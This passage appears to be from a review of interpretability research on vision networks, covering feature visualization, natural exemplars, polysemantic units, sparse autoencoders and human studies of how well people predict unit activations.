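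Görgün and colleagues don't report the check for VITAL, their method of matching the activation statistics of reference images, but they did compare activations in the layer just before the class scores. In their two-dimensional plot, photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters. Visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method all fell on a single point away from the photographs, whereas VITAL's fell in the middle of the clusters for the correct breeds.

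They also computed FID, a distance that compares the averages and correlations of these activations across two sets of images. Lower values mean a closer match to photographs. For ResNet-50, the distance was 422 for the Fourier method, 361 for MACO (which fixes an image's frequency content to that of photographs), 59 for VITAL and 36 for DeepInversion. VITAL and DeepInversion both use activation statistics as targets, which partly explains their lower distances. MACO has no such target, and matching the frequency content of photographs brought its images only a little closer to them. The late rise in similarity that Geirhos and colleagues saw in Inception-V1 may therefore not occur in every network.

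DeepInversion has the smallest distance here, and its images fell in the right clusters. But Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them, so an image can produce activations similar to a photograph's without being recognisable to a person.

Similar activations don't prove that two images produce an answer in the same way, either. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studies a related problem in attribution methods that optimise an altered version of a photograph: the network can give the altered version the same class score through different internal computations. In ResNet-50, adding constraints kept the activations closer to those of the original photograph. But the paper treats this closeness only as evidence of geometric similarity, and uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on the same units. The check on Inception-V1 has no such intervention,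 so some of the units it compares may be active without affecting the class score.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reported a more favourable result for synthetic images. It applied Olah and colleagues' method to directions for concepts such as "cat", "boat" and "pool table". The images showed exaggerated features of the intended concepts and were consistent with the photographs that best matched each direction. However, the researchers judged this by eye and already knew the concepts. The images could also still fail the path check, since a picture can have the right content and still excite the wrong units on the way.

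### What a maximum reveals about a function

Suppose that the optimisation worked perfectly and returned the exact image with the highest activation. It would still be unclear how the unit responds to everything else. Let $x$ be how feathery an image is, from 0 to 1, and take two invented units:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^{20}$$

Both units have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations would be identical. But at $x = 0.8$, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.01. The first is above half its maximum for half of all inputs, and the second only when $x$ exceeds about 0.97. "Feathers" is therefore a good label for the first unit, but the second needs something like "images filled with feathers and nothing else".

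Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the user knows where a function reaches its minimum and maximum, and its value at each point. A *decoder* is any rule that uses this information to predict the whole function. The simplest decoder predicts the midpoint between the two values for every input, so its error is never more than half the range. If the values run from 0 to 1, it predicts 0.5 everywhere and is off by at most 0.5.

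According to the theorem, no decoder has a better guarantee, even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, monotonic (only rises or only falls), or piecewise affine (made of straight pieces).

The proof needs only two functions with the same four facts. On inputs from 0 to 1, let

$$p(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad q(x) = 2x - p(x)$$

The function $p$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1, while $q$ climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. (The flat stretches reach the same extremes at other points, but tilting them slightly would remove those ties and hardly change anything else.) At $x = 0.5$, $p$ is 0 and $q$ is 1, but a decoder has to make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

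The four facts don't even show whether the value at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because a tiny network can compute either function exactly.

The table gives the results for each kind of function. "No" means that no decoder can guarantee a correct answer for every function of that kind. In the middle column, "No" also rules out approximate predictions.

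| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its values? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises its average error on some data | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
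| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It never goes above a straight line joining two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of a single input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The theorem allows each pixel to take any value from 0 to 1, so the feature visualization of a weighted sum shows only which weights are positive and which are negative. If the length of the whole image were fixed instead, the visualization could be a scaled copy of the weights. Suppose one unit measures the brightness of the first of two pixels, and another measures the darkness of the second. An image with the first pixel white and the second black maximises both units, and the reverse image minimises both.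 Although the units share these visualizations, they respond differently when both pixels are white: the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. A limit on overall length would separate them, because each visualization would then change only the pixel that affects its unit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that adding such a penalty could make predictions reliable for this class of functions.

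Limiting a function's slope can also help. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be $f(x) = x$. This rules out $x^{20}$, whose slope reaches 20. With a limit of 2, $p$ and $q$ are both possible again. Networks that are robust to adversarial changes tend to be less steep, which gives some theoretical support to the preference for them in visualization studies. But a labeller would have a guarantee only if they knew the limit for the unit in question and that limit was small.

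Natural exemplars pass the path check automatically because they are photographs, but they have the same weakness. Two units can share their top ten photographs and respond differently to the rest. Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorems extend to natural exemplars.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* gives a related example from a real image generator, a diffusion model whose features can be more active at some denoising steps than at others. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a step at which the feature was less often among the most active ones on ordinary data, so how strongly it could respond did not match how often the model used it.

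### What the theorem means for trained units

The theorem guarantees a large error only in the worst case, on some input for some function, and that input might not resemble any realistic photograph. A labeller could have a small average error on photographs and still be badly wrong on an image halfway between the two extremes. Units that behave like the counterexamples may also be rare in trained networks.

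Geirhos and colleagues treat this last point as an open problem. They argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and so are not contrived. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the functions' simplicity shows only that such units are possible, and a labeller would want to know how common they are.

People can use feature visualizations to predict, more often than chance, which of two photographs excites a unit more. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, since a person's way of interpreting visualizations may happen to suit a particular unit. For every function the person interprets correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the same interpretation gets wrong. This is a problem only if trained networks contain units like the second function. If most trained units respond more strongly to images that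 look more like their visualizations, people will usually predict correctly, but they will have no guarantee and won't be able to tell from a visualization whether its unit is an exception.

If simple functions are easier to infer from a maximum, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the visualizations. They ran 512 steps of gradient ascent starting from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and recorded how much the gradient's direction changed between steps, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit.

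Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). The relationship weakened over the full 512 steps. A second measure, how far the images strayed from a straight line between start and finish, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The paper calls this preliminary evidence, but even that may be too strong, because only one of the two measures supports the prediction, and only near the start of the ascent.

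On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration and generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. For the units $f$ and $g$, the picture would be a good source for the hypothesis "feathers". Recording both units' activations on photographs with few, some and many feathers would then show how the units differ, without any synthesised image.

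## Why several labels can fit the same feature

The pictures of the invented units $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{20}$ identify feathers as the subject and leave only the units' response to weaker instances uncertain. Pictures of real units often leave the subject uncertain too. This happens for several separate reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't address the others.

### Things that appear together

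Two of the "quill" features that Wong and colleagues examined seemed to show feathers and a glass bottle. If all nine of a unit's natural exemplars show a quill beside an ink bottle, the unit could be responding to the quill, the bottle or the pair, as with the dog and the tennis ball. More photographs of the same kind don't help, because all three labels fit them equally well. Only photographs of one object without the other help, and these can be scarce. If one quill photograph in twenty lacks a bottle, nine quill photographs drawn at random will all include one 63 per cent of the time.

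Location can settle some of these cases. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ask the same question about a unit that responds to planes and may need the sky behind them. They partly answer it by comparing the unit's activation map with regions that people have marked as "plane" or "sky", instead of looking at whole photographs. A LIME highlight can also help because it marks a region of the image. But location doesn't help when two properties occupy the same pixels, as whiteness and a feathery texture do in a white quill.

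### Dog, fur or brown texture

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues synthesised an image for unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. The image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they added the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they changed the label to something closer to fur texture. The natural exemplars broadly fit the new label, but they also included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

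If every exemplar shows a brown dog, the labels "dog", "fur" and "brown texture" all pass the usual check of whether the exemplars match the label. Telling them apart requires photographs that fit only one label each, such as a grey hairless dog, a white rabbit and a plank of oak. Even then, there may be no single right label. A unit could respond strongly to brown fur, moderately to white fur and weakly to oak, in which case each label describes part of its behaviour.

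### One unit, two templates

Some units respond to two patterns that have no sensible label in common. The simplest case is a unit that compares an image with two templates and outputs the larger match:

$$a(x) = \max(u \cdot x,\; v \cdot x), \qquad \lVert u \rVert = 1.1, \quad \lVert v \rVert = 1.0$$

If the templates $u$ and $v$ are at right angles and every image has length 1, the image that activates the feature most is a scaled copy of $u$, with an activation of 1.1. A scaled copy of $v$ has an activation of 1.0, which is 91 per cent as much. A labeller who sees only the best image has no hint of $v$.

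Natural exemplars can fail in the same way. If each template has 100 photographs that resemble it, with cosine similarities spread evenly from 0.80 to 0.90, the best match to the second template has an activation of 0.90. About 82 of the photographs that resemble the first template exceed that, so the top nine exemplars, and even the top eighty, all resemble the first template.

Gradient ascent can find both templates, whereas a perfect optimiser would always return the one with the higher activation. Each step moves the image closer to whichever template it already matches better. Random noise is equally likely to favour either template, so half of all runs end at the second one, and the chance that five runs all miss it is only 3 per cent. But a labeller who keeps only the image with the highest activation discards the evidence of the second template.

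A diversity term makes the search for different templates deliberate. Suppose it subtracts $\lambda$ times the cosine similarity of two images, with negative similarities counted as zero. Two copies of the first template then score $2.2 - \lambda$, and one copy of each template scores 2.1, so the search favours including the second template when $\lambda$ is above 0.1. However, the term also affects units that have only one template. For a unit with just the first, the two images start to differ once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.55, and each picks up content that has no effect on the unit's activation. If the second template had a length of only 0.5, it would appear only above about 0.61, where images for single-template units already contain such artefacts. A labeller who doesn't know how many templates a unit has can't tell a weak second pattern from an artefact without testing it on photographs.

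In GoogLeNet, the diversity term produced four kinds of curve for one unit and several kinds of ball for another. Olah and colleagues would have liked footballs to separate cleanly from golf and tennis balls, but the term doesn't guarantee natural divisions like this. They suggest that clustering dataset images may split a feature more naturally. They describe earlier work in which Wei and colleagues recorded activations over a whole training set, clustered them, and synthesised an image for each cluster centre. But clustering can only find patterns in the images it is given, so in the two-template example, the top 50 photographs form one cluster and the full 200 form two.

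### Polysemantic units and superposition

Unit 55 in a later layer of GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The label "animal face" could cover both the cats and the foxes, but a label that also included the cars would have to be a list.

The most common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles. Two units and three concepts are enough to show how this could work. Let the units' outputs, before any ReLU, be:

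| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| Tree | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Unit 1 gives the same output for a cat and a car, so it looks polysemantic. But a unit in the next layer can still detect cars. With weights of 0.50 and −0.87, it gets 1 from a car and −0.5 from a cat or a tree, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. This method fails only when concepts appear together. For example, a photograph with both a cat and a car lowers the car signal to 0.5. If most concepts are absent from most photographs, such overlaps are rare, and the network can represent a third concept with little interference.

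Larger layers can represent far more concepts. In a layer of 2,048 units, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so concepts represented by those directions barely interfere with each other. The layer can therefore hold many more than 2,048 nearly orthogonal directions, most of which will involve many units.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, final version 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in ResNet-50 and VGG16. They learned new directions from each network's activations and scored how concentrated each direction was, from 0 if it was spread evenly over all units to 1 if it coincided with a single unit. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which they interpret as more superposition in ResNet-50. That is plausible, but spread-out directions would also appear in a network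 that had enough units for its concepts but mixed two concepts across two units. The scores support the weaker claim that single units are often the wrong thing to label.

### Medium and maximal activation

A unit can also respond to different things at different strengths. Feature visualization and natural exemplars show only the strongest responses. The automatic methods that La Rosa and colleagues set out to extend were similarly limited, usually looking only at the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations.

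La Rosa and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they took the image positions where the activation fell in that range and searched for the formula of three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky", whose hand-marked regions best overlapped with those positions. They applied this mainly to the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

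Unit 455 responded to streets across its whole activation range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Unit 368's labels involved windmills in one part of its range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. An image made by maximising unit 368 would represent only the top part of its range, at best.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85 per cent of them polysemantic across the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31 per cent, but they looked only at the highest activations. Some of the increase comes from the stricter test, which a unit passes only if its labels in all five activation ranges are related. If each range independently had a 31 per cent chance of an incoherent label, 84 per cent of units would fail the test. La Rosa and colleagues also call their judgements subjective. Still, about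 15 per cent of the units had related labels in all five ranges, so one label can be adequate for some units.

The lowest activations seem to carry little meaning. In the bottom range, 93 per cent of units had default labels, mostly combinations of colours. The share was 37 per cent in the next range and close to zero above that. In untrained networks, the same kind of label appeared in every range.

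A label that covers only the highest activations leaves out others that also affect the network's classification. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) found that predictions changed by similar amounts for the narrow top range of activations and for the wider ranges.

### Units that respond to something missing

A unit's activation can also be high because something is absent from the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an *encoded absence* as a concept whose presence lowers a unit's activation. To encode an absence, a unit needs a negative weight for that concept and something else to activate it. For example, a unit that computes "Border Collie minus Leonberger" (two dog breeds) has a high activation when the photograph shows a Border Collie and no Leonberger.

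Neither feature visualization nor LIME shows the second half of this label, the absence of a Leonberger. Maximising the activation produces an image with as little of the Leonberger as possible, and LIME can only highlight patches that are in the photograph.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that detected red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that detected green. The patches that activated this output most contained red and blue pixels but no green ones, and integrated gradients marked only the red and blue pixels. A labeller would have written "red and blue dots", even though these dots were equally common in images with and without green pixels.

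They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the decision layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation after each kind of patch was added.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
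| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, although they changed only one corner of the image. Random patches had little effect, so losing that corner doesn't explain the drop. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, where even the most activating patch slightly lowered the average activation.

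The formulas from compositional searches sometimes contain a NOT, as in "street AND NOT car". The NOT means only that the unit's active positions don't overlap with the negated concept, not that the concept inhibits the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in negated concepts, they found practically no more effect than with random patches.

In ResNet-50, the inhibiting patches often came from a closely related class, as in the channel with the Border Collie and the Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues judged this pattern by eye, but they also ran an experiment in which absence clearly affects the network's answers. They added a colourful patch to every benign lesion in a set of skin photographs and trained a network on the set. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the network classified 88 per cent of malignant lesions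 correctly when they had no patch, but only 17 per cent when they did, because it still took a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising that evidence as well raised the 17 per cent to 43, which is still far below 88, so the patch still influenced the network.

The usual methods can reveal inhibition if one synthesises an image that minimises the activation, or runs an attribution method on photographs from other classes and looks for negative values. Both work best on the value before ReLU, since a unit that outputs zero after ReLU may be inhibited or may just have nothing to respond to. This ambiguity also limits what LIME can show on the photographs with the lowest activations. If a deep feature has the value max(0, collie − Leonberger), a photograph of a Leonberger alone gives zero whether or not LIME hides the dog. Only a photograph that contains both breeds would give the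 Leonberger a negative coefficient.

Some studies show people a unit's least activating photographs beside its exemplars. The contrast is useful, but it can help people choose correctly without identifying the feature. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the least activating photographs but replaced the exemplars with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. For ResNet-50, participants still picked the more activating of two new photographs 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They could do this by recognising what the unit did not respond to.

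### Labelling directions instead of units

If units mix concepts, the obvious remedy is to label better directions instead. In 2024, Colin and colleagues compared units with such directions. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations on these into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The factorisation uses only non-negative numbers, like the outputs of ReLU. Participants saw nine exemplars and chose which of two new photographs matched them.

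When the contrasting photographs came from similar classes, which made recognising the class less of a shortcut, participants were right 85.1 per cent of the time for directions and 76.2 per cent for units in ResNet-50. In VGG16 the figures were 81.5 and 77.1 per cent. Directions were easier to interpret in deeper layers, but the trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that the principal components of AlexNet's activations (the directions along which they vary most) were more interpretable than its units.

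Part of the advantage in the first study probably comes from how the direction was chosen. It represents the most common pattern among a unit's exemplars, so its own exemplars should be more uniform. Labelling it leaves the unit's other patterns unlabelled. The task also measures whether people can recognise a shared pattern, which they would do easily with nine photographs of quills beside ink bottles.

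Sparse autoencoders look for directions across a whole layer at once. Given a vector of activations $e$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and $z$ holds the new features, which usually outnumber the original units. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes $\hat{e}$ as close to $e$ as possible while holding most of $z$ at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the few largest values. For the two units above, an ideal autoencoder would find three features, one each for cats, cars and trees. But the training objective doesn't involve human concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an accurate and sparse reconstruction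 doesn't guarantee that anyone can name the features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that most activate a feature resemble one another. When people compared two sets of images, they judged the set with the higher score to be more uniform in 79 per cent of cases. This validates the score as a measure of similarity among those images, so the score is mainly evidence about what activates a feature most strongly.

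In 2026, Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers (two trained with class labels and four foundation models) and asked people to label the features. For each feature, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine exemplars and heatmaps of where the feature was active. One task was to click where the feature would be active in a new image, and another was to describe the feature. The researchers measured agreement by using a text encoder to score how similar different people's descriptions were, with identical descriptions scoring 1.

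| Network | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.43 |

People could usually locate the features, but their descriptions agreed only moderately. Some of that disagreement may come from people describing the same thing at different levels, since "dog" and "fur" would count as partly different. All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with class labels. Networks whose features were active in small regions scored higher on both tasks, perhaps because a small region rules out more of the things that appear together. With only six networks, though, other differences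 between them could explain the pattern. The study didn't test the networks' original units, so it can't show whether the autoencoders made labelling easier.

Chiaburu and colleagues (September 2026) are more pessimistic. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. For each feature, a language model read captions of image patches along with the feature's activations and proposed a label. It then used the label to predict the activations on patches from other images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations. These scores didn't track the monosemanticity score, so a feature set may score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

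In a small survey covering 14 images and two features, the language model's scores did correlate with people's (0.62), but the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may also reflect poor captions instead of poor features. They prompted the captioning model to describe textures, shapes and colours in each patch. The captions given to the labeller for a dog feature would therefore mostly describe brown texture, and many of the resulting labels were generic.

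## What people can predict from the pictures, and confirmation bias in reading them

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph, so researchers can test a unit's pictures before anyone agrees on a label. They show people the pictures and ask them to predict something about the unit that the researchers already know. A group in Tübingen has run several such experiments since 2020 and found that people predict better from plain photographs than from synthesised images.

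### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people's understanding of channels in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel on one side of the screen and nine that activated it very little on the other. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's ranking and one from the bottom. The participant chose the photograph they expected to activate the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the answer.

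The pictures at the sides were either feature visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method or natural photographs. The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with the photographs. Without either, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs than with the synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

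A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many pictures people saw. With a single strongly activating picture, accuracy was 64 per cent for a synthetic image (65 in the paper's abstract) and 73 per cent for a photograph. With the full set of 18, accuracy was 72 per cent for synthetic images, ten points lower than in the first experiment, and 91 per cent for photographs, about the same as in the first.

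Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because people can match them to the test photographs by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because people want to know how a network responds to photographs. That is a good defence of the comparison, but participants could still be matching by appearance. A participant can match a quill on a desk to nine other quills on desks without knowing whether the channel responds to the quill or the desk.

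Participants who knew feature visualization, or at least convolutional networks, did not do significantly better than lay participants (p = 0.44). Accuracy was slightly higher for channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable than for randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant with either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). With only ten participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

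### Predicting which patch matters

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, someone who has studied a unit's visualizations should be able to tell which part of a photograph activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

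The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of it with a 90 × 90 pixel square, about a sixth of the image, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath. They tried every position of the square and kept the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought would activate the channel more, in effect predicting the result of a simplified LIME that uses one movable square instead of superpixels.

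The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison had 50 in each of five groups. Four groups saw either synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, or exemplars blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most. The fifth group saw no reference pictures.

To see how much the pictures helped in either experiment, suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and flips a coin in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

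$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2c - 1$$

The last column of the table applies this to the measured accuracies. Both columns are in per cent.

| Task | Reference pictures | Correct | Known, if the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 participants | Natural | 92 | 84 |
| Two photographs, 10 participants | Synthetic | 82 | 64 |
| Two photographs, 23 participants | One natural | 73 | 46 |
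| Two photographs, 23 participants | One synthetic | 64 | 28 |
| Covered patch | Synthetic | 67 | 34 |
| Covered patch | Natural, mixed or blurred | 66–67 | 32–34 |
| Covered patch | None | 60 | 20 |

In the patch task, synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives did. People who saw them were right 67 per cent of the time (the abstract says 68). Zimmermann and colleagues also tried rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the version that leaves the main object visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the version whose square covers the less varied pixels. The pictures therefore improved accuracy by at most about four percentage points over a simple rule.

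This is good evidence that synthetic images don't give people special causal insight, at least for Olah and colleagues' method and this network. It is weaker evidence that people understand units badly, because the task itself has limits. The square is so large that it often covers several things at once. People did worse on photographs where moving the square barely changed the activation. Even the blurred exemplars, which showed participants exactly where to look, didn't raise accuracy. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and beat the crowdworkers by only 1 to 6 points.

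Accuracy also varied a lot between units. Participants were nearly always right for a few units, but for one they consistently chose the wrong answer. The average accuracy of 67 per cent therefore doesn't indicate how far to trust the pictures of any particular unit.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task to test whether units had become easier to understand as networks improved. There was reason to expect this, because a larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several concepts. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's.

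The study compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 randomly chosen units. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and people scored lower on the vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Natural exemplars helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. With synthetic images, people's accuracy also seemed to fall as networks became better classifiers. But researchers had developed the visualization recipe largely on GoogLeNet, and the 2023 study retuned only some of its settings for each network. The newer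 networks' synthetic images may therefore have been worse for reasons unrelated to the networks' units.

Synthetic images helped people significantly more with a robust ResNet-50 than with a standard one, so people would probably have done worse in Wong and colleagues' studies with the standard network's feature visualizations.

All these results come from the easiest version of the task, in which one test photograph is near the top of the unit's ranking and the other near the bottom. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two ResNet-50s with less extreme test photographs and the same reference pictures. They first went down to the 99th percentile of activation. In a set of 1.28 million photographs, about 12,800 lie above that percentile, and someone who looks at nine exemplars sees almost none of them.

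Accuracy fell sharply at this first step, to near chance with synthetic images. With natural exemplars, it kept falling as the researchers moved to the 95th and then the 85th percentile. Units that people understood well in the easy task weren't necessarily easier to understand in the harder ones.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses had a different cause from its slightly weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations and found that they tail off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. This doesn't rule out different causes, because La Rosa and colleagues found units in a smaller ResNet whose labels changed from one activation range to the next. Whether or not the harder task is fair, scores of 80 or 90 per cent in the easy task support the peak claim, that the most activating images share something visible, but give very little support to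 the selectivity claim.

### Right choices from wrong labels

The invented unit from the opening section responds to fine strands. The easy task might pair the close-up of a quill (activation 9.0) with the red car (0.3). Participants will choose the quill whether they think the unit detects feathers, think it detects fine strands, or are sure only that it doesn't detect cars. A harder task would pair the fern (6.4) with the penguin (0.8), because participants who think the unit detects feathers will wrongly choose the penguin, while those who think it detects fine strands will choose the fern.

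Participants seem to use such shortcuts. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised to see people choose correctly and couldn't explain how. Three participants in that study stressed that the least activating pictures were important to their decisions.

Colin and colleagues measured the shortcut directly in the 2026 control experiment by replacing the exemplars with uninformative photographs from the middle of the ranking. They found 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. These different baselines complicate any comparison between the two networks.

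In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the maximum possible gain over the baseline, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for the transformer. Both networks then score about 57 per cent. The safer conclusion is that the original three-point gap doesn't indicate which network is easier to understand.

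In their own tests, Colin and colleagues ask people to click where a feature is active or to describe it in words, so people can't answer by elimination. A labeller can still click correctly while misunderstanding the feature, since someone who thinks it is "fox" and someone who thinks it is "orange fur" would click on the same animal.

### Scoring units without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so researchers have looked for a measure that a computer can calculate instead.

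Measures that don't involve people have sometimes failed to distinguish between explanation methods. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared methods by hiding parts of images and measuring how well people and a classifier still recognised them. People's accuracy differed clearly between methods, but the classifier's did not. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used human judgement as its standard and proposed simulating the two-photograph task.

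Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score. Their program takes the same reference and test photographs a person would see and compares each test photograph with the references using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of image similarity.

Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and a set of references $E$. The strongly activating references are $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$. For each test photograph, the program computes

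$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

which is positive if the photograph looks more like the strongly activating set. The probability of a correct choice between the exciting photograph $q^+$ and the other one $q^-$ is then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs. If the exciting photograph has similarities of 0.50 and 0.20 to the two sets, and the other has 0.25 and 0.35, the two differences are 0.30 and −0.10. Their gap of 0.40 gives a probability of about 0.92. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed 0.65, and it reports scores of 0.99. The value makes sense only as a divisor.)

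The only adjustable number is the 0.16, which Zimmermann and colleagues set using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged in 2023. Across those units, the machine and human scores correlated at 0.80. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because of random variation in the human scores.

They also made predictions for units that nobody had tested. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores (easy) and the 42 with the lowest (hard), then recruited 236 people to judge them. The scores averaged 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones. People's accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with the predictions.

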